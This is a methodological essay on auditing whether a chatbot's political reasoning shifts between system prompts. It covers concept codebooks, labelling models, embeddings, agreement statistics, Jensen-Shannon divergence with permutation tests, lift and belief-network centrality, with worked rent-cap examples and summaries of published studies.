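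The coder can find the concept the argument depends on by removing each one in turn. Without equality, the answer still has a reason for compulsory schooling and a reply to the parents. The argument depends on liberty, because equality alone would favour schooling but wouldn't explain why the parents' right should give way. If the answer had stopped after its second sentence, this test would not have identified one concept, so the codebook should allow "no single concept".

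The coder also records links between concepts. In this answer, liberty outranks parental authority when the two conflict. Liberty and equality both support the law, but the answer contains no relation between them, and the coder should not add one. Education gets no code because it came from the question.

A word count would have miscoded this answer, since "right" appears twice and "liberty" never does. The coding also involves some judgement, because another coder could treat the parents' right as a kind of liberty, namely freedom from state interference. The answer would then contain two meanings of liberty, and the conflict would be within one concept instead of between two. Either reading is acceptable, but everyone coding the library's answers has to use the same one, so the codebook needs to specify which.

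At least one earlier study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), coded models' reasons in this way. Language models chose actions in simulated international crises and explained their choices. A model then labeled each explanation with one or two primary frames and up to four secondary ones, from a list based on theories of international relations such as realism. Separating primary from secondary frames is a simple way to record how much weight each frame carries, though frames still leave out meaning.

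### A concept network from 62,045 tweets

The closest worked example of configurational coding is a study of people's posts rather than model answers. In *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026) analysed 62,045 tweets about race that 607 accounts posted between 2012 and 2022. They treat an ideology as a network of concepts on four levels, from most abstract to most concrete.

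| Level | What it contains | Number in the codebook | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Ideals that guide conduct | 13 | Solidarity across marginalised groups |
| Attitudes | Judgements for or against something | 28 | Support for reparations |
| Beliefs | Judgements about what is true | 35 | Talk about race causes division |
| Rationalizations | Reasons that justify a belief | 36 | Jim Crow ended long ago, so racism can't explain inequality now |

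The levels differ from Freeden's layers, which depend on how much an ideology needs a concept and not on how abstract the concept is.

The 112 concepts came from the ideologies of colour-blindness, intersectionality and white supremacy. Colour-blindness holds broadly that the United States has moved beyond race. Intersectionality holds that identities such as race, gender and class combine, that inequality is mainly structural, and that change should start with the most marginalised people. Joseph and colleagues drew up the list from their earlier close reading of tweets, refined it with the language model Claude Fable 5.0, and settled the final version by hand. They assigned 22 concepts to more than one ideology. Where the ideologies give a value different meanings, the codebook has separate entries, such as "equality" for treating everyone the same and "equity" for treating people differently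 where fair outcomes require it. This works only for meanings the researchers thought of beforehand.

#### Labelling the tweets

A small open-weight model, GPT OSS 20B, then labelled each tweet. Its instructions were to code a concept only if the tweet engaged with it, not just because the tweet shared a topic or a word with it. For each concept, the model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 and recorded whether the thinking was the author's own or someone else's, and whether the tweet supported or rejected the concept. For example, a tweet that accuses a politician of ties to the Ku Klux Klan brings up white supremacy without endorsing it. The model produced 73,112 labels, and the analysis used the 58,815 in which authors supported a concept in their own voice. Auditors of chatbots should make the same two distinctions, because chatbots often describe views without endorsing them.

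#### Finding the ideologies

Joseph and colleagues next fitted a statistical model of which accounts express which concepts. In its simplest version, the expected rate r at which account a expresses concept u is

log r(a,u) = m(u) + Σₖ θ(a,k) η(k,u) + μ(a)

Here m(u) reflects how common the concept is in all the tweets, and μ(a) allows for accounts that express more concepts than others. The term θ(a,k) is how fully the account belongs to ideology k, and η(k,u) is how much that ideology raises the concept's rate. The value "collective liberation" had an η of 1.09 for intersectionality, so an account that belonged wholly to that ideology would express it at about three times the background rate (e^1.09 ≈ 2.97).

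A second part of the model estimates links between concepts. It counts how often an account expresses two concepts in the same year and compares this with the number expected from their separate rates. Any excess across all accounts goes into a shared layer, which stands for common culture. A further excess among an ideology's adherents counts as a link within that ideology. Links can join only concepts on the same or neighbouring levels, and never join support for a policy with opposition to it.

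Joseph and colleagues fixed three accounts with well-established views for each ideology and let the model infer the rest, including which concepts belonged to which ideology. They checked the result using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a concept the researchers had assigned to an ideology above one they had not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the average for colour-blindness and intersectionality was 0.878.

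They also tested whether each set of concepts held together, using a coherence ratio:

C = total strength of links between concepts inside the ideology / total strength of links from inside to outside

If the inside links add up to 30 and the crossing links to 20, the ratio is 1.5. To check whether such a ratio could arise by chance, the permutation test draws 1,000 random sets of concepts, matched to the real set in size, mix of levels and how well connected the concepts are, and recalculates the ratio for each. If four of the random sets had a ratio at least as high as the real one, p would be (1 + 4) / (1 + 1,000), or about 0.005. The test gave p < 0.01 for both ideologies.

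The three most distinctive concepts in the intersectionality network were all values, while those in the colour-blindness network were an attitude and two beliefs. Yet the values in the intersectionality network had few links with one another (a density of 0.048, against 0.32 for colour-blindness), and its beliefs had many (0.32 against 0.11). An auditor therefore needs to record both how often a concept appears in a set of answers and how closely it is linked to other concepts.

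#### What the model did not recover

When Joseph and colleagues added white supremacy, no version of the model produced three coherent ideologies with accounts assigned to each. They attribute this to the rarity of white supremacist content on Twitter, but the model may also have failed to distinguish white supremacy from colour-blindness. The codebook assigns several concepts to both, such as opposition to affirmative action. The simpler of the two versions assigned 28 per cent of accounts to white supremacy and none to colour-blindness, which had 36 per cent in the two-ideology model. Adding a third ideology with no fixed accounts did not help either, because the model assigned no accounts to it.

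Nobody checked the labels by hand, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors could explain any of their results. In the example they give, GPT OSS labelled a tweet by a prominent advocate of intersectionality, "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real", with the colour-blind belief that race is a superficial trait. The statistical model gave this account a near-zero chance of expressing that belief, and Joseph and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to choose which labels people should check. An auditor could do the same but should never correct the labels automatically, because a configuration shift would also appear as concepts that are out of character for the baseline.

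The codebook and labelling prompt would transfer to a chatbot fairly easily, but the statistical model would not, because it learns what an ideology contains by comparing hundreds of authors. The library has one chatbot and two prompts, so treating every wording of each prompt as a separate author would still give the auditor only eight.

The model also treats each ideology as fixed for the whole decade. Jankowski, Schneider and Tepe (2022), in *How stable are ‘left’ and ‘right’?*, tested for change directly by comparing what German parliamentary candidates wrote about "left" and "right" in surveys before and after the 2015 migration crisis. They used structural topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Following Freeden, they expected peripheral meanings to change more readily than core ones. The core concepts remained stable, and the main change was in one peripheral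 concept, racism, which candidates mostly associated with "right". This fits Freeden's theory, but the study covers only one country and one crisis, and a system prompt could change a chatbot's core concepts overnight, while events rarely change a politician's that quickly. The finding is still a good reason to include peripheral concepts in the codebook, even if omitting them would save an auditor time.

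### Measuring meaning with embeddings

Embeddings offer a way to compare meanings without a list of them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and a program learns it from a large collection of writing. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, on the theory that they also have similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

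cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists multiplied number by number, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), which each have length 5, this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Kraft and Klemmensen (2023) used embeddings to study 349 British and American political speeches in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*. They started with a dictionary of moral words in five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Politicians on the left used words from each group about as often as politicians on the right, and both sides mostly used the same words within each group.

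They then took every sentence that contained a moral word, removed that word, and computed a weighted average of the embeddings of the remaining words. This average roughly represents what the sentence is about. For each speech, they compared these sentences with sentences from other speeches by the same party and by the other party. If politicians of both parties used the moral words in the same contexts, a speech's sentences would be as similar to the other party's as to those of its own party.

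In Britain, the contexts in which the parties used words differed most clearly for words about fairness. In the American speeches, the parties' contexts differed only for words about loyalty, and the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). The clearest American result came from 1,000 newsletters that senators emailed to supporters in 2020. There, the parties used all five groups of words in different contexts, and the difference was largest for fairness, which both parties mentioned about equally often.

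#### Topic and meaning

One of Kraft and Klemmensen's examples also shows the method's main weakness. In a 2016 presidential debate, Hillary Clinton said that the wealthy should pay their "fair share". Two similar remarks of hers scored 0.90 and 0.83 against that sentence. Two remarks by Donald Trump, about NATO countries not paying their fair share, scored 0.54 and 0.47. But both candidates could mean the same thing by the phrase, that everyone should pay what they owe, and differ only about who isn't paying. The low scores reflect a change of topic at least as much as a change of meaning. Kraft and Klemmensen acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

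Because the model answers the same questions under both prompts, the auditor can compare sentences about liberty one question at a time, which removes most of the difference in topic. Averaging also ignores word order, so "equality needs liberty" and "liberty needs equality" would get the same embedding. Newer methods that process whole sentences account for order, but someone still has to read the sentences that score lowest, because a similarity score doesn't show how two meanings differ.

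Comparing members within each party matters as much as comparing the parties. Kraft and Klemmensen repeated their analysis with a method that averages a word's contexts across each party and compares the averages. They found significant differences for every group of words in every type of document. They argue that this method overstates the differences because it ignores variation among members of the same party. An auditor who compared average embeddings for two prompts without a noise floor would have the same problem.

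#### Counting neighbours

A simpler way to look for links between concepts is to count which words occur together. In *Semantic Network Analysis of Contested Political Concepts*, Nulty drew on both Gallie and Freeden to compare a socialist and a libertarian community on Reddit. He measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Among socialists, the closest neighbours of "freedom" included "democracy", "wealth" and "equality". Among libertarians, they included "choose", "associate", "restrict" and "liberty". These lists are close to what Freeden means by proximity, and they take very little work to produce. They can suggest entries for a codebook, but they can't show whether a writer thinks freedom needs equality or competes with it.

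*The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) uses factor analysis to find groups of words that occur together in texts about COVID-19 treatments. This reduces the reading needed, but experts still have to read enough to interpret each group as a discourse.

### People, labelling models and embeddings

| | Cost for the library's 1,600 answers | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
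| Human coders | About 133 hours per person, at five minutes an answer | Varies between people, so the auditor has to measure it | Different readings of ambiguous passages, influence of the coder's own politics |
| Labelling model | A little computing time | Often high, including in its mistakes | Following a label's name instead of its definition, drift towards neutral labels |
| Embeddings | Less still | The same text always gets the same numbers | Confusing topic with meaning, missing who holds a view |

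GPT OSS 20B runs on a single graphics card with about 16 gigabytes of memory, so a library could use it to label answers without sending them to an outside company.

#### Measuring agreement

The share of answers on which two coders agree can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 answers and each decides that the argument depends on equality in ten of them. They agree on 90 answers, but 85 of those are answers that neither picked. Of the 15 answers that at least one person picked, they agree on only five.

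Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each chose ten of 100 answers at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). With observed agreement of 90 per cent, kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fleiss's kappa does the same for three or more coders. The auditor should calculate kappa separately for presence, role, meaning and links, because coders could agree well on presence but poorly on meaning. If coders disagree about a meaning, they should first reread the codebook entry. If the answer itself is ambiguous, they should record both codes.

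Models often score well on consistency. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 was more reliable than human raters on political stance and sentiment. However, a model can be consistent and still repeat the same mistake, so the auditor also has to compare its labels with human ones.

#### Does the model follow the codebook?

Halterman and Keith gave models codebooks from political science to test whether the models applied the written definitions. In one test, they replaced informative labels such as RIOT with labels such as LABEL_1. In another, they swapped the labels so that each had the wrong definition. A model that followed the definitions would have done as well with the changed labels as with the originals, but both models did worse. In a third test, they added a rule that a category did not apply to documents that mentioned an elephant, and the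 models often applied it incorrectly.

The mistakes on real texts were similar. One codebook's category for support of the welfare state explicitly excluded education, but a model used it for a passage about education funding. The same model labelled an event a rally because the word "rally" was in the first sentence, although the event met the definition of a demonstration. When coding party manifestos into 142 categories, the models scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy. Training one of them on human-coded examples raised its score from 0.15 to 0.38.

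These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones should do much better. The tests are still worth running, because following a category's name instead of its definition is an especially serious fault when the concepts are contested. A labelling model that applies a default meaning of "equality" will miss the differences that the codebook is meant to record. The library's auditor could rename EQUAL INFLUENCE and EQUAL DUTIES as MEANING 1 and MEANING 2 and check whether the model still codes the answers the same way. Another easy check is to reverse the order of the entries, a change to which all four models that Halterman and Keith tested were sensitive.

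### Politics in the labelling model

A labelling model's own political bias can also affect the audit. According to *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, leading models tend to be left-leaning or centrist and have a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. Such a model might, for instance, label an argument from property as self-interest instead of liberty. A second labelling model from another company may have the same bias.

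The bias can also be towards the neutral category. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) had three small models label 280 tweets about abortion. Human coders had judged 67.5 per cent of the tweets to be against abortion, but one model labelled only 27.9 per cent that way and the other two 43.9 per cent each. They labelled many of the rest neutral. None of three alternative prompts fixed this, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 53.9 per cent. The study covered one topic and used models with only seven billion parameters each, so the size of the error may not carry over to other topics or larger models.

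Kotte also found that one model classified 43.0 per cent of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the true figure, but only because its errors cancelled out. It had missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 per cent of the others. An auditor should therefore compare labels answer by answer as well as in total.

Comparing two prompts cancels out some of the labelling model's bias, but not all of it. Suppose the property view of liberty appears in 20 per cent of the library's old answers and 50 per cent of the new ones, and the labelling model misses it four times out of ten. The audit would report 12 and 30 per cent, so a shift of 30 points would look like one of 18. If the errors depend on the style of the answers, they can make the audit report a shift that didn't happen. Suppose the property view appears in 40 per cent of answers under both prompts, but the labelling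 model misses it in 10 per cent of the long answers that contain it and 40 per cent of the short ones. If the old answers are all long and the new ones all short, the audit would report a fall from 36 to 24 per cent.

To catch this, people have to code a sample of answers from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them, and the auditor has to calculate the labelling model's errors separately for each prompt. The auditor can also write pairs of arguments with the same structure, one based on property and the other on personal development, and check that the labelling model gives liberty the same role in both. The human coders should have varied backgrounds and views, since Kotte cites research showing that coders' identities and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. A libertarian and a socialist who code the same sample independently are more likely to expose a slanted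 codebook entry than two people who vote the same way. Even complete agreement between them would show only that people can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes capture ideology.

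## Testing whether two sets of answers are arranged differently

Once the answers are coded, the auditor needs a distance measure for each part of a configuration and a noise floor to compare each distance with. A small invented example can show both.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot whether cities should cap rents, and collects 40 answers under prompt A and 40 under prompt B. Under each prompt, 30 answers oppose caps, none contains a blocked word, and 24 mention liberty, so a stance classifier, a keyword filter and a count of answers mentioning liberty would all show no change. But the main reason under A is liberty in 20 answers, welfare in 12, order in 4 and belonging in 4, while under B it is liberty in 8, welfare in 4, order in 12 and belonging in 16. A typical answer under A might object that landlords and tenants should be free to agree their own terms, while one under B might say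 that a free town should look after its own people in its own way.

### Weights

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are:

JSD = ½ Σ a log₂(a / m) + ½ Σ b log₂(b / m)

Here a is a reason's share of the answers under A, b is its share under B, and m is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 bits when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the two sets have no main reason in common. For liberty, a = 20/40 = 0.50, b = 8/40 = 0.20, and m = 0.35, so the first term is 0.50 × log₂(0.50 / 0.35) ≈ 0.2573.

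| Main reason | a | b | m | a log₂(a / m) | b log₂(b / m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.2573 | −0.1615 |
| Welfare | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1755 | −0.1000 |
| Order | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.1000 | 0.1755 |
| Belonging | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.1322 | 0.2712 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2006 | 0.1852 |

The divergence is the average of 0.2006 and 0.1852, or about 0.193 bits. Belonging contributes more than a third of this, which the auditor can see by averaging the last two numbers in its row. The divergence doesn't show which way the answers shifted, so the auditor should always report the shares with it.

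### What chance alone would produce

A permutation test estimates how large a divergence chance alone would produce if the labels A and B made no difference. The auditor pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40, calculates the divergence between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. As in Joseph and colleagues' test, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one, calculated after adding one to both the number of such shuffles and the total.

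The auditor can do a quick check without shuffling by using a standard approximation. If the answers are independent, 2 × N × ln 2 × JSD roughly follows a chi-square distribution, where N is the total number of answers and the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of reasons. With 80 answers, the multiplier is about 110.9. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom averages 3 and exceeds 7.81 one time in twenty. Dividing both by 110.9 gives an average chance divergence of about 0.03 bits and a 5% threshold of about 0.07 bits. The observed divergence of 0.193 is far above this threshold, and one at least as large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 shuffles.

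The same calculation shows how much the result depends on the number of answers. The first row is a rough estimate because the approximation is poor for small sets.

| Answers per prompt | Average divergence from chance | Exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 800 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

With ten answers per prompt, a divergence of 0.193 would not be statistically significant. With 800, the test would detect a shift of only five answers in every hundred from liberty to belonging (about 0.005 bits), so a significant change can still be small. A longer list of reasons also raises the threshold. With ten reasons instead of four and 40 answers per prompt, the divergence would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant.

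In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) applied a permutation test to whole answers without coding them. They turned each answer into an embedding and calculated two sets of similarities, one between pairs of baseline answers and one between baseline answers and answers to the changed prompt. Their test statistic was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets. They shuffled the answers rather than the similarity scores because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

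Their results show why a divergence is hard to interpret without its chance level. When they asked GPT-4 a healthcare question and told it to act as a doctor, the divergence was 0.22 and not significant. For a comedian it was 0.32 and highly significant. A role with no detectable effect therefore scored more than two-thirds as high as one with a highly significant effect. The method would suit an auditor who wants a quick test for any change, but a comedian's answers differ in tone as well as content, and the embeddings combine the two. Running the test on coded concepts avoids this problem, though it takes more work.

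In an audit with many questions, like the library's, the auditor should shuffle answers only within each question, because answers about schools differ from answers about taxes for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### Links

Lift measures whether two concepts appear together more often than they would by chance:

lift = answers containing both / answers expected to contain both

The expected number of answers containing both concepts is the number containing one times the number containing the other, divided by the total number of answers. A lift of 1 means no association, a higher value means the concepts tend to appear together, and a lower value means they tend to appear apart. In the rent-cap answers, liberty's links to individual choice and to belonging both change.

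| | Choice, prompt A | Choice, prompt B | Belonging, prompt A | Belonging, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the concept | 20 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Of these, with liberty | 18 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Expected with liberty | 24 × 20 / 40 = 12 | 24 × 10 / 40 = 6 | 24 × 8 / 40 = 4.8 | 24 × 24 / 40 = 14.4 |
| Lift | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.32 |

The finding that liberty goes with individual choice under A and with belonging under B is well supported. If the 24 mentions of liberty were scattered at random, 18 or more of them would coincide with choice under A only about once in 8,000 tries, and 19 or more with belonging under B about three times in 1,000. There is much weaker evidence that liberty appears less often than expected by chance with choice under B or with belonging under A. Chance would produce four or fewer overlaps with choice under B 13 per cent of the time, and three or fewer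 with belonging under A 15 per cent of the time. Two more answers mentioning both liberty and belonging under A, with the totals unchanged, would have raised the lift for that pair from 0.63 to 1.04.

To test the changes in lift, the auditor shuffles whole answers between the two sets, keeping each answer's codes together, and recalculates the difference in lift each time. For these numbers, the p-values would be roughly 0.0005 for choice and 0.002 for belonging. The p-value for belonging is slightly too low, because each shuffled set contains about 16 mentions of belonging, while the real lift under A depends on only eight.

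### Meanings

For meanings, the usual measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. The simplest way to represent a concept as a list of numbers is to count its neighbours. Liberty's counts with choice and belonging are (18, 3) under A and (4, 19) under B, so

distance = 1 − (18 × 4 + 3 × 19) / (√(18² + 3²) × √(4² + 19²)) = 1 − 129 / 354.3 = 0.64

Some of this distance arises only because belonging became three times as common. Using the lifts instead of the counts corrects for that and gives a distance of 0.24. Positive pointwise mutual information, another common choice, takes the logarithm of each lift and replaces negative values with zero. It gives a distance of 1, the maximum for this method. Real lists have hundreds of entries and are less erratic than these lists of two, but the auditor still has to choose the method beforehand and compare the result with a noise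 floor. These distances also reuse the data behind the lifts, so they are not separate evidence that liberty changed its meaning.

In *Methodological Insights in Detecting Subtle Semantic Shifts*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2023) tested several such methods on political language. They compared how opposing Reddit communities, such as supporters of Hillary Clinton and of Donald Trump in 2016, used 12 politically loaded words in English and 12 in Dutch. As a control, they randomly split one community's comments in half. A method succeeded on a word if it measured a larger distance between the communities than between the halves.

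Static embeddings, which give each word one list of numbers per collection of texts, could detect the differences. Distances between contextualised embeddings, which give a word a new list in every sentence, gave no clear signal, even when the researchers altered the texts to create extreme shifts. They think the model's original training outweighed the new contexts. Contextualised embeddings are therefore not necessarily better for an audit, even though they are newer.

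Static embeddings need a lot of text, however. The smallest collection in the study had about 2.3 million tokens, while the library's 1,600 answers would contain roughly 320,000 words. A third method that worked in the study may be more practical. It hides the word and has a language model predict what belongs in the gap. If the most likely substitutes for "freedom" were "choice" under A and "self-rule" under B, the auditor would learn both that the meaning had changed and how.

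### Many comparisons

A codebook with ten concepts has 45 possible links. If the auditor tests each link at the usual threshold of 0.05 and none has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011. The change in liberty's link to choice (p = 0.0005) would pass, but the change in its link to belonging (p = 0.002) would not.

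With the stricter threshold, keeping an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of a given size would take slightly more than twice as many answers for 45 tests as for one, according to an approximation given by Rauba and colleagues. The auditor also needs more shuffles, since 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001. Naming a few comparisons before looking at the answers reduces both requirements. If the auditor had chosen only liberty's links to choice and belonging in advance, the threshold would be 0.025 and both changes would pass. Links found by searching all 45 can still be worth reporting as leads to check with new answers.

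### When a paraphrase changes as much as the prompt

All the rent-cap results so far assume that the answers are independent and that each prompt has a single wording. Suppose the auditor now rewords prompt A without changing what it asks for and collects 40 more answers. The main reason is liberty in 4 of them, welfare in 10, order in 8 and belonging in 18.

| Comparison | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|
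| A and B | 0.193 |
| A and its paraphrase | 0.206 |
| The paraphrase and B | 0.045 |

Rewording A changed the weights slightly more than switching to B did. The difference between B and the paraphrase is 0.045, which is below the threshold of 0.07, so chance could explain it. The first test was right that these exact texts of A and B produce different answers, and users of the chatbot would notice the difference. But the auditor can no longer attribute the difference to what B asks for. With variation between wordings included, the noise floor is at least 0.206.

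Collecting more answers does not solve the problem. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama 3 model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording of the question raised the share of "yes" answers from 87.0 to 94.8 per cent. With 168,700 answers to each version, an ordinary test showed clearly that the two shares differed, though the difference would have no practical importance.

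To fix this, they compare the new question with a set of paraphrases. They estimate the share of "yes" answers for each paraphrase, find the one closest to the new question's share, and report a change only if even that gap exceeds a threshold. With this test, adding dots to Fisher's initials rarely counted as a change. Replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist" counted as a change, and so did replacing it with "geneticist" when there were enough answers. The researchers themselves decided which wordings were equivalent, and they included "biostatistician" but not "geneticist".

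The full experiment used more than 20 million one-word answers, which cost about $200 to generate. Nobody could code that many political arguments, but the nearest-paraphrase rule also works on a small scale. In the rent-cap example, it would mean comparing B with the paraphrase instead of the original A, and that comparison would show no shift.

If the auditor uses several wordings of each prompt, the permutation test can also account for them. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another, so they are not interchangeable with answers to another wording. The auditor should therefore shuffle all the answers to a wording as a group. The number of wordings then limits how small the p-value can be.

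| Wordings of each prompt | Distinct ways to divide them into two equal groups | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 1,716 | 0.0006 |

The library's four wordings of each prompt are just enough for one test at the 0.05 threshold. To pass the corrected threshold for 45 links, it would need at least seven wordings, however many answers it collected.

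The library's earlier check compared two wordings of the old prompt with the other two. Four wordings can be split into pairs in three ways, and the auditor should report all three results because one odd wording can make a single split misleading. Smaller sets also diverge more by chance, so the auditor should compare these results with a test of 400 old answers against 400 new ones, not 800 against 800.

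### Finding the central concepts

Divergence and lift deal with one or two concepts at a time. To find the concept that holds a configuration together, an auditor has to look at all the links at once. Sociologists have a method for doing this with survey answers, and unlike Joseph and colleagues' coherence ratio, it does not require choosing a group of concepts beforehand.

*Belief Network Analysis* (Boutyline and Vaisey, 2017) treats 40 political beliefs from a survey of 1,543 Americans in 2000 as points in a network. The link between two beliefs has a length of 1 / r², where r is their correlation, so strongly correlated beliefs are close together. A belief's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other beliefs that pass through it. For example, suppose beliefs A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with belief C and 0.36 with each other. The direct path from A to B has a length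 of 1 / 0.36², or 7.7, and the path through C has a length of 2 / 0.6², or 5.6, so the shortest path goes through C.

The method assumes that people derive their other beliefs from a central one, with some error at each step. Beliefs several steps from the centre are therefore only weakly correlated with each other, and the shortest path between them tends to pass through the central belief. Boutyline and Vaisey show that the central belief does not always have the highest total correlation with the others, so the simpler method of adding up each belief's correlations may not identify it.

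The researchers used the network to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that people's political views come from their ideas about raising children. Identification as liberal or conservative lay on 35 per cent of the shortest paths, while three questions about parenting together lay on 7 per cent. When they resampled the respondents 1,000 times, ideological identity had the highest betweenness every time. The rest of the ranking was much less certain. Support for limited government came second, but its betweenness could have been from 11 to 67 per cent of that of ideological identity.

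The centre was less certain in smaller groups. Only 11 of 44 demographic subgroups had a statistically reliable centre, which was ideological identity in all 11. Among people who knew little about politics, religiosity had the highest average score, but resampling could move it from the centre to the edge. An analyst who drew that network without resampling would probably have reported a religious core that the data could not support.

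Boutyline and Vaisey also checked whether pairs of beliefs that went together in one group were opposed in another, counting only correlations that were significant in both groups. In a typical comparison, 1.3 per cent changed sign. By that rule, neither of liberty's links in the rent-cap example counts as a reversal, because each is significant under only one prompt.

Fishman and Davis (2022), in *Change We Can Believe In*, tracked belief networks over time and found that symbolic preferences stayed central and that the networks of politically knowledgeable people became denser. They also warn that such networks describe populations, although researchers often interpret them with theories about individuals. Similarly, in an audit, a link between liberty and belonging across 40 answers does not show that either is derived from the other in any one answer, so coders also have to record the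 links stated in individual answers.

*Response Item network (ResIN)*, a later method, is closer to Freeden's theory. It treats every possible response to a survey question as a separate point, so "strongly agree" and "disagree" can have different neighbours. An auditor could likewise give each meaning of liberty its own point, so that a change of meaning would appear as a change in the network. But ten concepts with three meanings each make 30 points and 405 links between different concepts, so each link would rest on far fewer answers.

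Small samples are a serious problem for all these networks. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2017), in *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy*, simulated 500 people from a network of eight equally central points. The network they estimated closely resembled the true one, but some points looked much more central than others. The type of network they studied requires 55 estimates for ten points and 1,275 for 50.

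They recommend dropping some of the cases, estimating the network again, and checking whether the order of centrality stays the same. By a common standard, the new scores should still correlate at 0.7 or more with the original ones in 95 per cent of samples after dropping half the cases. In *The interrelationships between parental wisdom, psychological resilience, and their children's emotional competence*, a 2026 study, the order held only if researchers dropped no more than 5.2 per cent of cases. Betweenness was the least stable measure, and strength, the sum of a point's direct links, was the most stable. An auditor therefore has to choose between betweenness, which is designed to find the centre, and strength, which gives more consistent results. Forty answers are too few for either. The library's 800 answers per prompt might be enough for strength, but they come from only four wordings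 and 20 questions, so they carry less information than 800 independent survey responses.

Networks built from lift or correlation can also miss a concept because it is too common. If liberty appeared in all 40 answers, its lift with every other concept would be exactly 1, and it would seem to have no links. The network could therefore leave out the clearest core concept. Counting how many of the library's 20 questions bring up each concept would catch such a concept.

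## Checking that the measure captures ideology

A permutation test can show that two prompts produce different answers, but not that the difference is ideological. Suppose prompt B in the rent-cap example had also asked for a warmer tone. Phrases such as "our town" and "our neighbours" might then only express friendliness, but a coder could record them under "belonging". The auditor would mistake a real difference in tone for a difference in ideology.

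### Rival explanations

The likeliest alternatives to an ideological shift are changes in topic, tone, length or politeness, and obedient imitation of a role.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Record what each answer is about and compare only answers on the same subject | The difference disappears within subjects |
| Tone | Rewrite the old answers in the new tone without changing any claim, then code them | The rewritten answers look like the new ones |
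| Length | Cut the old answers to the length of the new ones, then code them | The shortened answers look like the new ones |
| Politeness | Ask the same questions as users with opposite views | The answers move towards each user's view |
| Imitation | Ask about subjects that the prompt doesn't mention | The difference appears only where the prompt supplied the view |

Two answers to the same question can cover different subjects. One answer on rent caps may discuss builders, while another discusses newcomers to the city. The topic test is strict because an ideology also influences which subjects come up. If a difference disappears when answers on the same subject are compared, the auditor should report it as a change of emphasis instead of discarding it.

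The tone test requires rewriting answers carefully so that only their tone changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had a language model rewrite academic answers about economics in the chatty style of an assistant. They told it to keep every argument and the political lean, and to add no caveats. They used the results as training data, but the same instructions would work for the library's old answers. The study also shows how tone can be mistaken for ideology. A prompt telling GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasises market efficiency changed the model's tone strongly and its politics less coherently, and the tone alone sometimes produced high scores.

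Unlike the other explanations, imitation doesn't make the shift any less real for the library's readers. The test shows how far the change extends, which may be only to a few stock phrases or as far as subjects on which the prompt gave no guidance.

### Trying the measure on known cases

In a known-group check, the auditor codes texts whose politics are known, such as party manifestos with the party names removed, and checks whether the coding separates them as expected. Texts from different camps often differ in topic as well as ideology. For example, Graham and colleagues collected 147 questions and answers from right-leaning American think tanks and 92 from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning set covers tax and economic policy, while the left-leaning set covers guns, immigration and the minimum wage, so a measure that detected only topics could separate them.

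The artificial economics texts are better matched. Claude Opus 4 answered 200 questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, always in dry academic prose. The right-leaning answer about the best tax base focuses on incentives and efficiency, while the left-leaning one focuses on inequality. The instructions banned moralistic language about fairness or freedom, so a coder would have to recognise the concepts without their usual names. But these texts may be more typical of each school than anything a real economist would write.

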